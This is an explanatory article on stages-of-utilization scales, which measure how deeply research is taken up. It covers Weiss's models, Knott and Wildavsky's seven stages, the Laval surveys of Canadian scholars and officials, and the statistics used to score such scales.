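# Stages-of-utilization scales: measuring how deeply research is taken up

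## What does it mean to say that research has been used?

A stages-of-utilization scale measures how deeply an organisation takes up research. Uptake, or utilization, means the use of research by people outside the group that produced it. The stages run from officials receiving the research to reading it, acting on it, and finally getting different results because of it. The political scientists Jack Knott and Aaron Wildavsky published the best-known version in 1980, and Réjean Landry and colleagues at Laval University in Quebec later turned it into survey questions. Most work with these scales concerns social science and government, but the same measurement problem arises in AI safety, where much research aims to change what AI companies and public bodies do.

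Suppose a town council pays a consultant to study road accidents near its schools. The consultant sends the report to every councillor, and the head of transport reads it closely. The next transport plan cites it twice. The council carries out two of the report's four recommendations, a pedestrian crossing and a lower speed limit. It drops the other two because they would remove parking spaces. One councillor, who had campaigned for the lower limit for years, says the council would have introduced it even without the report.

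Someone could reasonably say that the council used the report when the head of transport read it, when the planners cited it, or when workmen built the crossing. A stricter judge would wait to see whether accidents fall, and might not count the speed limit at all. The choice matters to anyone counting how much research a government uses, because each answer gives a different total.

### The search for decisions

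Many observers in the 1970s started from a strict answer, that research has been used when it tips a decision. They had in mind what the National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) describes as the rational model of policy. In this model, officials identify a problem, set their goals, list the options, predict the results of each, and pick the option whose predicted results best match the goals. Research supplies information that the officials lack. If policy worked this way, it would be easy to find uses of research by taking a decision and asking which study had tipped it.

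The sociologist Carol Weiss and two colleagues at Columbia University asked 155 senior officials in federal, state and local mental health agencies whether they consciously used social science research in reaching decisions. Weiss reported the results in *Knowledge Creep and Decision Accretion* (1980). Eleven percent said they never did, 22 percent said they did not do so consciously, 10 percent said they did but could not describe how, and 50 percent described general uses, such as keeping up with the field. Only 7 percent gave specific uses, and few of those tied a particular finding to a particular decision, although the interviewers pressed them hard. When asked to name a study that had helped them, 72 percent named one. Many of them objected that the question was meaningless, because they could not separate what one study had contributed from everything else they knew.

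These are officials' accounts of themselves, and Weiss at first suspected they were too favourable to research. Even so, they contained hardly any of the clear cases observers had expected.

Part of the explanation is that a lot has to go right. Weiss (1979), in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, wrote of an "extraordinary concatenation of circumstances". According to AcaWiki's summary of the article, there must be a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it, and an issue that depends at least partly on information. Someone must work out what information the decision needs. A study must then provide it in terms that fit the actual choice, with clear and well-supported findings. The findings must reach the officials before they decide, the officials must understand them, and no strong political interest can oppose them. As an illustration, if each of these eight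 conditions held three times in four, independently of the others, all eight would hold together about one time in ten.

The other part of the explanation, which surprised Weiss's team more, was that many of the officials did not think they made decisions. In trial interviews, a question about the decisions they made caused so much discomfort that the team dropped it. Federal officials said that Congress decided and they wrote guidelines. State officials said they passed money along, and local directors said that the rules left them little room. Weiss argued that policy in large organisations often "accretes". For example, a local programme phones a federal agency to ask what to do when it has more applicants than places, and a staff member improvises some advice. Three more cities call within weeks and get the same advice. By then it has become policy, though nobody has compared a list of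 options or had a reason to look for a study.

Research sometimes leads directly to a decision. The National Research Council mentions census counts, which determine each state's seats in Congress almost by formula, and clinicians who choose a treatment based on the evidence. But it considers such cases uncommon, and cites an estimate that programmes backed by evidence made up less than 0.2 percent of US nonmilitary discretionary spending in fiscal 2011.

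### Weiss's many meanings

Weiss concluded that officials seemed to ignore research because observers had been looking for the wrong thing. Her 1979 article set out seven meanings that people give to "using research."

Two of Weiss's seven models follow the old view that research leads directly to action. In the knowledge-driven model, basic research leads to applied research, then to development and application. She thought this rare in social science, where findings seldom compel anyone to act or become a technology. In the problem-solving model, officials and researchers agree on a goal, and a study helps to choose the means. She called it "wildly optimistic" to expect commissioned studies to work this way regularly.

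The other five models are looser. In the interactive model, researchers work with journalists, planners, politicians and interest groups to make sense of a problem, and research is only one of the contributions. In the political model, the participants have already taken sides, and one side uses research to support its position. The tactical model covers cases where the findings hardly matter, such as when an agency uses research to deflect criticism or funds academics who later defend its budget. In the enlightenment model, which Weiss thought the most common, concepts and generalisations from many studies filter into how officials and the informed public see an issue. The last model treats research as one part of a society's intellectual life, which both follows and influences the fashions of its time.

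Weiss warned that enlightenment could become "endarkenment", because wrong or oversimplified ideas spread by the same route as sound ones.

### Three kinds of use

Much of the later literature works with a shorter list of three kinds, and Weiss's interviews contain an example of each.

Instrumental use means that research directly shapes a particular decision or action. For example, the director of a local clinic was worried that only about 35 percent of the people who applied for service continued with it. The director searched the literature for ways to make the first meetings more effective and found papers that helped.

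Conceptual use means that research changes how people understand a problem without settling a particular decision. One official, a psychiatrist committed to the medical model of mental illness, named an article in *Science* on diagnosis and labelling and mentioned being aware that a label is sometimes not in the patient's interest. The official did not describe any particular decision that followed from the article.

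Symbolic use means invoking research to justify a position, or a delay, that has other causes. An official who prepared testimony for budget hearings said Congress was the one setting in which to "give a damn about references".

All three kinds of use could be present in the town. The crossing is an instrumental use. If the head of transport now thinks about sightlines instead of careless children, that is a conceptual use. The councillor who cites the report to support a speed limit that was decided on long ago is using it symbolically.

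Real cases are harder to sort into these kinds. One of Weiss's officials described reading research to clarify a question before taking a position, then hurrying to find every article that supported it. The same reading served two purposes, days or weeks apart. In a content analysis of policymaking published by the William T. Grant Foundation, 73 percent of the observed instances of conceptual use also involved an attempt to persuade other policymakers. The National Research Council adds that researchers cannot observe what users are thinking, and that users themselves probably cannot separate the kinds sharply. The three kinds are useful concepts, but counts of how often each occurs may be unreliable.

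### Events and processes

Landry, Amara and Lamari (2001), in *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization*, distinguish two ways of measuring research use. One treats use as an event, which they call a product, and measures whether a particular study changed a particular decision. The other treats use as a process and measures how far the research got in that process.

Event measurement requires researchers to judge what the council would have done without the consultant's report. That may be clear enough for the crossing, but for the speed limit it depends on whether one believes the councillor. Two recommendations had no effect, so the count is one use, perhaps two. Researchers can also count conceptual and symbolic uses, but Landry and colleagues, following the political scientist Robert Rich, object that these become catch-all categories.

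Process measurement gives a fuller record of the same case. The council received the report, at least one senior official read it, the planners cited it, and the council adopted half of it, though the effect on accidents is still unknown. Much of this can be checked against minutes and documents. The method also records the many officials in Weiss's interviews who read research constantly but could not name a decision it had changed. However, it does not show what the council would have done without the report, because it records the speed limit as adopted whether or not the report influenced the decision.

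A ladder is a process instrument that treats uptake as ordered stages, each meant to build on the one before. Using a ladder therefore means assuming that the stages form a sequence, which the town's record does not require.

### Ordered scales and cumulative scales

An ordered scale ranks things without measuring the distance between them. In a race, for example, the runner in second place may have beaten the runner in third by a second or by a minute. Likewise, a utilization scale ranks adopting research above citing it, but we can't tell from the ranking whether the step from citing to adopting is as large as the step from receiving to reading.

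Trochim explains in *Guttman Scaling* that a person who agrees with any item on a cumulative scale will also agree with all the earlier ones. School arithmetic comes close to this pattern, since a pupil who can do long division can almost certainly multiply, and a pupil who can multiply can add. The total score on a cumulative scale therefore determines every answer, so four out of ten means yes to the first four items and no to the other six.

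The claim that the stages are cumulative can be tested because it rules out most patterns of answers. Six yes-or-no questions allow 64 patterns, but a perfectly cumulative scale permits only seven: all no, yes to the first alone, yes to the first two, and so on up to all six. Any other pattern contains a Guttman error, named after Louis Guttman, who developed this kind of scale. An engineer who builds the crossing on a colleague's word, without having read the report, would produce one.

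Some errors will turn up in almost any survey, so the test compares their number with what chance would produce. One such measure, which *A latent trait approach to measuring HIV/AIDS related stigma in healthcare professionals* sets out, is Loevinger's *H*:

*H* = 1 − (observed errors ÷ errors expected by chance)

If chance would give 40 errors and the survey contains 10, *H* is 0.75. A perfect cumulative scale scores 1, and a set of unrelated questions scores about 0.

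Landry and colleagues call their scale cumulative, meaning that each stage "builds on" the one below. This can be read loosely as a description of how uptake usually proceeds, in which case a few skipped stages are not a problem. The strict reading, that research must pass every earlier stage to reach a later one, matters when a researcher reports a single score and expects readers to infer from it which stages the research passed.

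### What Cronbach's alpha shows

Survey researchers often support a scale with a different statistic, Cronbach's alpha, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach introduced in 1951. It usually lies between 0 and 1 and expresses how closely the answers to a set of questions go together. In its simplest form it depends on two quantities, the number of questions *k* and the average correlation between them *r*:

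alpha = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Cronbach's alpha rises with the number of questions, even when their average correlation stays the same. With an average correlation of 0.4, six questions give an alpha of 0.80 and twelve give 0.89. Tavakol and Dennick (2011) warn about this effect in *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha*. They report that recommended values run from 0.70 to 0.95, and add that a value above 0.90 may only mean that some questions repeat each other.

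Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021), in *Rejoinder*, describe alpha as a lower bound on the reliability of a test score, meaning its freedom from random error. A high alpha does not establish that the questions measure a single thing, but *Cronbach's alpha in mathematics education research* documents published work that assumes it does.

Alpha also doesn't show whether stages come in order. Testing whether a scale is cumulative requires counting Guttman errors. Alpha stays the same when the questions are reordered, and it can be low even when the order is perfect. Suppose 90 percent of respondents say yes to one question and 10 percent say yes to a second, and everyone who says yes to the second also says yes to the first. There are no Guttman errors and *H* is 1, but the correlation between the answers is only 0.11 and alpha is 0.2.

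### Does reading count?

Statistics cannot settle where a ladder should begin. Laura Leviton and Edward Hughes, who reviewed research on the use of evaluations in 1981, held that merely reading an evaluation is not use. For an evaluation to count as used, people must seriously discuss its results in debate over a policy or programme, and there must be evidence that they would have thought or acted differently without it. A ladder gives credit for both the head of transport's careful reading and the two citations in the transport plan, but by Leviton and Hughes's standard the reading does not count, and the citations could count only if they came out of a real argument about the findings.

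Leviton and Hughes had a point, since everyone in an office can receive a report without it changing anything. But their second criterion brings back the difficulties of the counterfactual. Of the officials Weiss's team interviewed, 22 percent said they did not use research "consciously." Most of them believed that their reading had shaped their work, but they could not have proved it. If Weiss is right that research mainly enters policy through what officials have absorbed over the years, then much of its influence starts with reading, and a scale without the lower stages would miss that influence.

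## What are Knott and Wildavsky's seven stages, and how did later versions change them?

In *If Dissemination is the Solution, What is the Problem?*, Knott and Wildavsky (1980) listed seven levels at which someone might say that an official has used research. Their article is an essay, and they derived the levels by argument rather than from a survey. They did not think any one level had to be the standard for use. Leviton and Hughes, writing a year later, wanted a single standard, and reading research did not meet it.

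### Why keep the levels apart?

Dissemination means getting research results to people who might use them, for instance by mailing reports, holding briefings or writing summaries. People who complain that governments ignore research often propose more of it. The essay's title asks what problem they expect it to solve. A better mailing list may be enough if officials never receive the studies, but another briefing will achieve nothing if they have already read a study, agreed with it and lost the vote. Knott and Wildavsky therefore wanted any plan for spreading research to state which level it aims at.

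The level of use researchers aim for affects how they should write. In *Defining Utilization*, which advises climate scientists who want decision-makers to use their work, Shafer points out that a decision-maker may go to one source to learn about a subject and to another to persuade colleagues. A long technical report might teach her a great deal but be useless for convincing colleagues who don't have time to read it. Researchers who only want her to understand the subject can write for her alone, but if they want her to persuade her colleagues, they have to write for them too.

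Different organisations can reasonably aim at different levels. A statistical office that publishes population figures may be content if planners receive and understand them, while a charity that paid for a study of drownings may care only about whether fewer people drown. The choice of level also implies a view of where the researcher's job ends. As Shafer summarises it, anyone who counts receipt as use assumes that the analyst's only duty is to produce the information.

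Later writers mostly treated the levels as grades. De Goede, Putters and colleagues (2010), who wanted a way to study how Dutch municipalities use epidemiological research in their health policies, describe the stages in *Knowledge in process?* as a normative ladder on which "the higher the step, the better". Landry and colleagues likewise presume that each stage is more important than the one before. The list doesn't imply this ranking, though it is a natural assumption because most people who pay for research hope that something will come of it. An official who reads a weak study carefully and then decides not to use it has handled it well, but would have scored higher by acting on it.

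### One report, seven stages

Shafer summarises the 1980 stages in a table, as do de Goede and colleagues. Both tables list the same names in the same order, and their definitions mostly agree. Shafer's definitions are more concrete and can be illustrated with an invented case.

Suppose a university team studies deaths during heat waves in a county's care homes and finds that most occurred in homes without a cooled room. In a report to the county's health director, the team recommends that every home have a cooled room and that inspectors measure indoor temperatures each July.

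**Reception** means that the report reaches the decision-maker. An observer would see an email in her inbox or a copy on her desk, but could not tell from this whether she had opened it.

**Cognition** means that the director reads the report. De Goede and colleagues also require that she understand it. If she comes away thinking that the team wants air conditioning in every bedroom, she has read the report without understanding it. An observer could check her understanding by asking her to explain the recommendations.

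**Reference** means that the report changes how the director sees the issue, as in "frame of reference". Before reading it, she thought of heat deaths as a sad consequence of age and illness. Now she thinks they result from a fault in the buildings, which the county could do something about. This change is hard to observe. The best evidence would be a difference in what she said about heat deaths before and after she read the report, but a conversation with a nurse might have caused that difference instead.

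In Shafer's version, **effort** means that the director uses the report to persuade others. An observer might see her present it to the county board. De Goede and colleagues define the stage as efforts to get the results into policy, including efforts that fail, so she reaches it even if the board votes her down. If she has the power to issue the rule herself, she could meet their definition but not Shafer's, by working to turn the findings into policy without using the report to persuade anyone.

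**Adoption** means that a council or other governing body adopts at least one of the report's recommendations. The observer would find the vote in the board's minutes. Requiring cooled rooms but rejecting the inspections would still count. De Goede and colleagues require instead that the report directly influenced the policy. The two tests usually give the same result, but they differ if the board had already settled on the rule before the report arrived, as the town had with its speed limit.

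Shafer's wording also assumes there are recommendations to adopt. De Goede and colleagues note that Dutch regional health services usually end their reports on the population's health with the conclusion that "something must be done", and give less attention to what that should be. Such a report might still influence a council's policy, even if it contains no recommendation the council could adopt.

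**Implementation** means that the agency makes the recommendations part of its operations. The observer would now have to leave the office to check that inspectors carry thermometers in July and that the homes' cooled rooms are open to residents.

**Impact** means that the report changed some aspect of the problem it addressed. The observer would compare heat deaths before and after the rule, allowing for how hot each summer was, and ideally look at neighbouring counties without the rule. De Goede and colleagues describe this stage as successfully implemented policy that the research initiated. Their definition requires success, whereas Shafer's would also cover a change for the worse. If homes switched off fans everywhere else to pay for the cooled room, and more residents died, the report would have had an impact in Shafer's sense.

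The first four stages describe one person, but in this case adoption describes a board, implementation an agency, and impact the residents. De Goede and colleagues separate the use of research by individuals from its use in the policy process, and suggest that an adapted, more detailed version of the scale could measure the process. The distinction matters when a report has more than one reader, because the definitions don't specify whether to grade the county by the official who got furthest or by the typical official. If the report goes to ten county officials, of whom four read it and one changes her mind, the county has reached reference by the first method but only reception by the second.

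Real cases can be hard to assign to a stage even when research clearly led to action. Shafer describes how the Bush administration sent the National Academies of Sciences thirteen questions about climate change, including how far to trust the models in the reports of the IPCC, the United Nations climate panel. The Academy assembled a panel and answered each question. Shafer says this led the administration to restructure its climate programmes and involve more senior officials in them. Shafer presents this as instrumental use, and the restructuring looks like implementation. But in Shafer's account, the Academy's role was to answer questions. If it did not recommend the restructuring, the administration changed its operations without adopting a recommendation, and the case does not clearly fit any stage.

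### From levels to an index

The stages became a measuring instrument about ten years after the essay. According to Landry and colleagues, Lester and Wilds (1990) and Lester (1993) used them to build an index of how far officials in US state agencies used research. An index combines the answers about several stages into one number, so a researcher can compare officials by their overall use. Landry and colleagues say that researchers in earlier work with utilization scales combined the stages in this way and tried to identify factors that explained the extent of use.

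With such a number, researchers could test whether, across hundreds of officials, those who met researchers more often also used more research. Case studies of how one agency had handled one report could not easily show this. Landry and colleagues, who cite Lester (1993) among others, describe a field still in its infancy, with many case studies and normative works but few quantitative studies.

The index also turned the stages from alternatives into parts of a single total. In the essay, someone planning to spread research would pick one stage to aim at. A planner who cares only about cognition has no use for the total.

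Adding the stages together also makes their order more important. Landry and colleagues describe the index of state officials as based on cumulative stages. If officials can skip stages, and each stage counts for one point, two officials could both score three after using a report very differently. One might have received it, read it and changed her mind. The other might have received it and left it unread but, because a trusted colleague had praised it, argued for its recommendations and got them adopted.

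### Three versions

Landry and colleagues list six often-cited alternatives to Knott and Wildavsky's 1980 scale, including Hall's levels of use, the Pelz and Horsley research utilization index and Larsen's information utilization scale. They objected that these scales overemphasized instrumental use, covered only particular uses such as the use of evaluations, or relied more on perceptions than on observable behaviour. They thought the 1980 scale, which was also well known, avoided these faults.

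The Laval group used two modified versions of the scale, each with six stages. It sent one to Canadian social scientists in 1998 and used the other in a survey of Canadian government officials. The table compares both with the original 1980 stages, which are given in Shafer's wording, slightly shortened.

| Position | 1980 essay | Survey of Canadian scholars | Survey of Canadian officials |
|---|---|---|---|
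| 1 | Reception: the decision-maker receives the report | Transmission: the scholar sends results to the practitioners and professionals concerned | Reception: the official receives the research |
| 2 | Cognition: the decision-maker reads it | Cognition: practitioners read and understand the scholar's reports | Cognition: the official reads and understands it |
| 3 | Reference: it changes the decision-maker's outlook | Reference: practitioners cite the work in reports, studies and strategies | Discussion: the official takes part in meetings about it |
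| 4 | Effort: the decision-maker uses it to persuade others | Effort: practitioners make efforts to adopt the results | Reference: the official cites it in reports or documents |
| 5 | Adoption: a governing body adopts one or more recommendations | Influence: the results influence practitioners' choices and decisions | Effort: the official makes efforts to get the results used |
| 6 | Implementation: the agency builds recommendations into its operations | Application: the results give rise to applications and extensions | Influence: the research influences decisions |
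| 7 | Impact: the report changes some aspect of the problem | (no such stage) | (no such stage) |

### Two meanings of "reference"

The largest change was to the reference stage, which kept its name but went from meaning a changed outlook in the 1980 scale to meaning citation in the two Canadian surveys. Shafer defines the 1980 stage as a changed outlook, as do de Goede and colleagues, who match it with conceptual use. The scholars' questionnaire in the Canadian surveys asked whether practitioners had cited the respondent's work "as a reference" in their reports, studies and strategies of action.

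An official can reach reference in one sense without the other. The health director might be convinced that care homes need cooled rooms but never cite the heat report, because county plans don't have footnotes. She has then reached reference in the 1980 sense but not in the survey sense. Another official might learn nothing from the report but add it to the bibliography of a plan already written, which counts as reference only in the survey sense.

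A citation is much easier to establish than a changed outlook. Anyone can search a plan for the report's title, while a change in outlook has to be inferred from what a person says, and the person may not know when or why it happened. A scholar answering a questionnaire about other people's use of research is even less able to judge, having perhaps met the readers once or not at all. Landry and colleagues may have made the switch because they preferred observable behaviour, although they praised the 1980 scale for relying on such behaviour, and its reference stage is one of the hardest to observe.

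In the 1980 scale, only the reference stage recorded a change in how officials think, and neither later survey has a stage for such a change. Weiss thought that research mostly affects policy by gradually changing officials' thinking. In the surveys, cognition covers only understanding, and influence concerns decisions. An official whose view of a problem has shifted, but who has not yet cited anything, pressed for anything or decided anything, therefore gets the same grade as one who understood the report but did not change their view.

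The new meaning also makes the order of the stages less natural. People plausibly change their minds about a problem before they try to persuade others, so a changed outlook fits well just below effort. It is less clear why someone would cite a report before pressing for its recommendations. The director could argue for the rule at the board's next meeting and cite the report months later, when the county publishes its plan.

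### What else moved

The bottom stage changed from reception, which happens to the decision-maker, to transmission, which the scholar does. If the university team sends the heat report to a director who retired last year, it has transmitted its results even though the county hasn't received them.

Only the officials' version has a discussion stage, which covers a kind of use that the other versions leave out. Much government work happens in meetings, and an official may take a finding to one without citing it or pushing for it. However, the stage is easier to meet than Leviton and Hughes's standard, since an official can reach it by sitting silently through a briefing.

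Adoption became influence, which requires a different kind of evidence. The board's vote has a date and a written record, but whether the report influenced the vote is a judgement about cause. The person making that judgement is either the researcher, who hopes the report had influence, or an official who may not remember. Influence is also broader than adoption in one respect. If the board rejects both recommendations but, because of the report, buys fans for the poorest homes, the report has influenced a decision even though neither recommendation was adopted.

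Both surveys also dropped the top two stages of the original scale, implementation and impact. The scholars' last stage, application, comes nearest to implementation but is looser, because a practitioner can apply or extend a result without making it part of an agency's routine. The officials' version ends at influence, so an official can reach the top stage by influencing a rule that nobody ever enforces. To answer a question about impact, respondents would need figures on outcomes and some idea of what would have happened without the research, and few scholars or officials have these to hand when they fill in a questionnaire.

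### Why the stages cannot be matched across versions

The heat report example shows how much the three versions differ. Suppose the director read and understood the report, changed her mind about heat deaths, discussed the report in two meetings, cited it in a plan and argued for the rule before the board. The next table gives the highest stage reached under each version as the case develops further.

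| What happens next | 1980 essay | Scholars' version | Officials' version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board votes the rule down | 4 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The board adopts the rule because of the report | 5 of 7 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| The county enforces the rule | 6 of 7 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Heat deaths fall as a result | 7 of 7 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

A failed campaign puts the report at the second-highest stage of the officials' version but only just past the middle of the 1980 scale. The officials' version has no stage after the board's vote for the rule, even though the care home residents are still no cooler at that point.

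Matching the stages by name does not solve the problem, because the same name can mean different things. If 40 percent of officials reached reference in one survey and 60 percent in another, a reader would need to know whether the question in each survey was about citations or changed minds. Names can be used inconsistently even within one article. Landry and colleagues once refer to "the echelon of adoption" when discussing their results, although none of their six stages has that name. The results they are summarising show that they mean effort.

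Even if the wording were identical, the versions would still differ in who answers and what the questions are about. The 1980 stages, as Shafer defines them, follow one report to one decision-maker. The scholars answered for other people, and about all their research of the previous five years. A scholar who wrote a report on care homes that practitioners cited, and another on school meals that practitioners applied, could truthfully claim both citation and application, although neither report was both cited and applied. The officials answered for themselves, about research by many different authors. Cognition has almost the same definition in all three versions, but a scholar who believes that practitioners understood a report is giving a different kind of evidence from an official who says "I understood it".

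## How do surveys turn the stages into scores, and what have they found?

To turn the stages into a score, a researcher has to decide which answers people may give and how to combine them. In its survey of scholars, the Laval group marked each answer as a pass or a fail and counted how many people passed each stage, while in its survey of officials it weighted the answers and added them up. A team at the University of Queensland later asked Australian academics about the six stages and also surveyed Australian officials, which allows a rough comparison between the people who produce research and the people who might use it.

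### Counting passes among Canadian scholars

Landry and colleagues tried to reach every faculty member in six social science disciplines, including anthropology and social work, at 55 Canadian universities. They took names from departmental websites and mailed a questionnaire to 3,252 people in January 1998. Of the 1,388 questionnaires that came back, 159 were unusable, often because the address was wrong or the addressee was an administrator. That left 1,229 usable replies, or 38 percent of those mailed.

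Each scholar read six statements, one for each stage from transmission to application, and said how often each had been true of their research over the previous five years. The possible answers were "never", "rarely", "sometimes", "usually" and "always". The team counted "sometimes" or higher as a pass. They excluded anyone who failed a stage from the count for all later stages, so each pass rate in the table is a share of the scholars who had passed the previous stage.

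| Stage | Passed | Failed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission | 868 | 361 | 70.6% |
| Cognition | 800 | 68 | 92.2% |
| Reference (citation) | 630 | 170 | 78.8% |
| Effort | 534 | 96 | 84.8% |
| Influence | 460 | 74 | 86.1% |
| Application | 412 | 48 | 89.6% |

About a third of the scholars reached application. Of the 817 who did not, 44 percent dropped out at transmission, meaning they rarely or never sent their results to practitioners. The next largest loss came at citation. After that, the share of scholars who passed rose with each stage, and nine in ten who said their work had influenced decisions also said practitioners had applied it.

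The numbers in the "passed" column could only fall from one stage to the next, because scholars who failed a stage were left out of later counts. Suppose a scholar rarely sends her work to anyone, but practitioners find her articles in journals and usually apply them. She fails at transmission and is grouped with colleagues whose work nobody outside the university has seen. The table therefore can't show how many scholars skipped a stage.

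Scores also depend heavily on the pass mark. "Sometimes" passes a stage and counts the same as "always", but "rarely" fails it. A scholar who answers "sometimes" to all six statements therefore reaches the top stage, while one whose work practitioners always receive, understand and cite, but rarely try to adopt, stops at reference. If practitioners had taken up one of a scholar's ten projects in five years, the scholar could reasonably answer either "rarely" or "sometimes".

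### What predicted the climb?

Landry and colleagues expected the effort and expense of reaching practitioners to explain how far up the scale a scholar's research gets. A scholar who wants practitioners to use her research has to meet them, rewrite her reports and spell out what they should do. Canadian research councils reimbursed the cost of reaching other academics more readily than the cost of reaching anyone else, so scholars largely had to pay for this work themselves. The team also expected the effort and expense to rise from stage to stage, because research has to fit an agency's situation closely before it can change what the agency does. If so, contacts with practitioners and efforts to adapt reports should matter most near the top of the scale.

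They tested this by comparing the scholars who passed with those who failed, separately for each stage. They used logistic regression to estimate how much each of eleven factors multiplies the odds of passing when the other ten stay the same. The next table lists the factors they reported as significant.

| To reach | Factors that went with higher odds | Factors that went with lower odds |
|---|---|---|
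| Transmission | Users' receptivity, external funding, dissemination efforts, contacts with users, adapted reports, quantitative methods, qualitative methods | Focus on advancing scholarship |
| Cognition | Users' receptivity, external funding, contacts with users | None |
| Reference (citation) | Users' receptivity, external funding, dissemination efforts, number of publications | None |
| Effort | Users' receptivity, external funding, adapted reports | None |
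| Influence | Users' receptivity, number of publications | None |
| Application | Adapted reports | University funding |

Users' receptivity stands out among the factors the team studied. The team measured it by asking scholars how far they agreed with six statements, such as that practitioners found their research pertinent and credible. The answers added up to a score out of 30, and each extra point multiplied the odds of transmission by about 1.19. For a scholar with a 50 percent chance of transmission, ten extra points would raise that chance to about 85 percent. Receptivity also had the largest proportional effect. A 10 percent rise in receptivity went with a 5.5 percent rise in the likelihood of transmission, compared with 1.4 percent for contacts with users, 1.3 percent for dissemination efforts and 0.6 percent for external funding.

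The cost theory did worse. Contacts with users mattered at the lowest stages, where the theory implied they should matter least, and had no detectable effect from citation upwards. Their effect on cognition is also doubtful. The table of results marks it as significant at the 10 percent level, but its p-value, the chance of an association at least that strong if there were none, was 0.13. Three other results marked as significant have the same problem. Two of them concern transmission, which leaves six solid predictors of transmission instead of eight.

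Landry and colleagues described the accuracy of their models as very good because each correctly sorted more than 80 percent of scholars into those who passed and those who failed. But most scholars passed each stage they attempted, so guessing that everyone passed would also be right most of the time. At transmission, that guess is right 71 percent of the time and the model 88 percent. At the next four stages, the model is more accurate than the guess by only one to three percentage points, and at application it is slightly less accurate. The comparison is approximate because the models leave out scholars who skipped questions. Still, it suggests that knowing eleven facts about a scholar helps very little in predicting what happens to research after it leaves the university.

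The transmission result also calls for caution because some of the model's predictors partly measured transmission itself. Two of the eight items in the measure of contacts were sending reports to ministries and government agencies and sending reports to private organisations. The measure of dissemination efforts included carrying out activities to spread results among users. This overlap may be why so many factors seemed to matter at the first stage and so few afterwards.

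The receptivity measure has a similar overlap. A scholar who agreed that her findings had "reached users at just the right moment" was also reporting that they had reached users. Another of the six statements, that her research took users' needs into account, describes the research rather than its audience. Including it weakens one of the study's more surprising results. The team found that focusing projects on users' needs never predicted passing a stage, and advised policymakers not to rely on it. But the model already counted attention to users' needs in the receptivity score, so the separate question had little left to explain.

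The authors' two main recommendations were that governments reward scholars for transmitting their results and build up agencies' capacity to receive research. The second has better support because receptivity predicted five of the six stages, although all the evidence about the agencies came from the scholars.

### One number for each official

In 2003, Landry, Lamari and Amara published a survey of 833 Canadian government officials. This time the users answered for themselves, about university research in general. For the first five stages, they reported how often they did what each stage describes, from receiving research to trying to get it used. For the last stage, they responded to the statement that university research influenced decisions in their administrative unit.

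The officials had the same five answers as the scholars, scored from 1 for "never" to 5 for "always", and could also choose "does not apply", which scored 0. The team multiplied each answer by the number of its stage and added the results:

index = (1 × reception) + (2 × cognition) + (3 × discussion) + (4 × reference) + (5 × effort) + (6 × influence)

The maximum score is 105 (5 × 21), for an official who answers "always" to everything. Unlike the pass mark, the index keeps the difference between "sometimes" and "always". But it can give very different kinds of official the same score, as two invented cases show.

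An analyst in a housing department always receives and reads research. She never discusses it, cites it or presses for its use, and as far as she knows it never influences her unit's decisions. A manager in another department never receives research, reads it or does anything else with it himself. But his unit has a specialist who follows the literature closely, and he knows that research always influences the unit's decisions.

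| Stage | Weight | Analyst's answer | Analyst's points | Manager's answer | Manager's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reception | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Cognition | 2 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Discussion | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Reference (citation) | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Effort | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Influence | 6 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 30 |
| Total | | | 33 | | 45 |

The manager, who has never read a study, outscores the analyst, who reads all of them. This is defensible if the purpose is to find out where research affects decisions, but it makes no sense if the purpose is to find out which officials use research. The problem arises because the last question is about the unit, while the other five are about the official. If the analyst moved to the manager's unit and worked exactly as before, her score would rise from 33 to 57.

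The ranking also depends on the weights. If every stage counted equally, the analyst would score 14 and the manager 10. Giving later stages more weight, on the grounds that they represent deeper use, doesn't determine which official ranks higher. Weights running from 5 for reception to 10 for influence would also rise by one at each stage, but they would put the analyst ahead by 89 to 85. Which official ranks higher depends on whether influence should count for more than receiving and reading together, and the order of the stages implies only that it should count for more than reading.

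A reader also can't work back from the total to the answers, as they could with a perfectly cumulative scale. An official would also score 45 if she always receives and reads research, sometimes discusses it, never cites it or argues for it, and rarely sees it influence decisions. Because the index adds up frequencies, a moderate score can come from occasional activity at every stage or frequent activity at one. The frequencies don't measure the amount of research either. Someone who receives one study a year and reads it can answer "always", while someone who receives fifty and reads half might answer "sometimes".

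An official who has used no research scores 21 by answering "never" to every question, but 0 by answering "does not apply" to every question. For officials who think every question applies to them, the scale therefore runs from 21 to 105, and a score of 45 is less than a third of the way up.

The officials' average score ranged from 41.03 to 56.62 across policy areas. An official who answered "rarely" to every question would score 42, and one who answered "sometimes" to every question would score 63, so the averages correspond to fairly infrequent use in every area. The 15.59-point gap between the highest and lowest areas is about three-quarters of one answer category on each question. It is also smaller than the 21-point difference between answering "never" throughout and answering "does not apply" throughout. If a quarter of the officials in one area had answered "does not apply" throughout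 where similar officials elsewhere answered "never", that alone would account for about a third of the gap.

The officials' answers had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.89, the same value that Landry and colleagues reported for the scholars. With six questions, this corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.57 between pairs of answers. That gives some reason to add the answers together, but it does not support the choice of weights.

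The best predictors of a high score were officials' efforts to acquire research, their links with researchers, a work setting that favoured research, and research that suited users. It mattered little whether the research aimed to advance scholarship or to meet users' needs. These findings from officials broadly agree with what the scholars had said about receptivity.

However, some of these predictors are almost part of the outcome. One of them, using research to understand programmes, is itself a form of use. An official who does that has almost certainly received and read some research, so she starts with a higher index by definition. Effort to acquire research has a milder version of the problem, since people who look for studies will usually receive some. Links with researchers are a more informative predictor, because an official could know several professors socially without reading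 their work.

### The Australian surveys

The scale reached Australia through a pilot survey of sociologists and criminologists. In *Utilization of social science research*, Cherney and McGee (2011) treated use as a cumulative process with six stages, as the Laval group had, and academics reported less use at later stages. A larger project followed at the University of Queensland's Institute for Social Science Research (ISSR) from 2010 to 2013, covering academics and officials. ISSR's *Utilisation of Social Science Research* lists more than a dozen articles from it.

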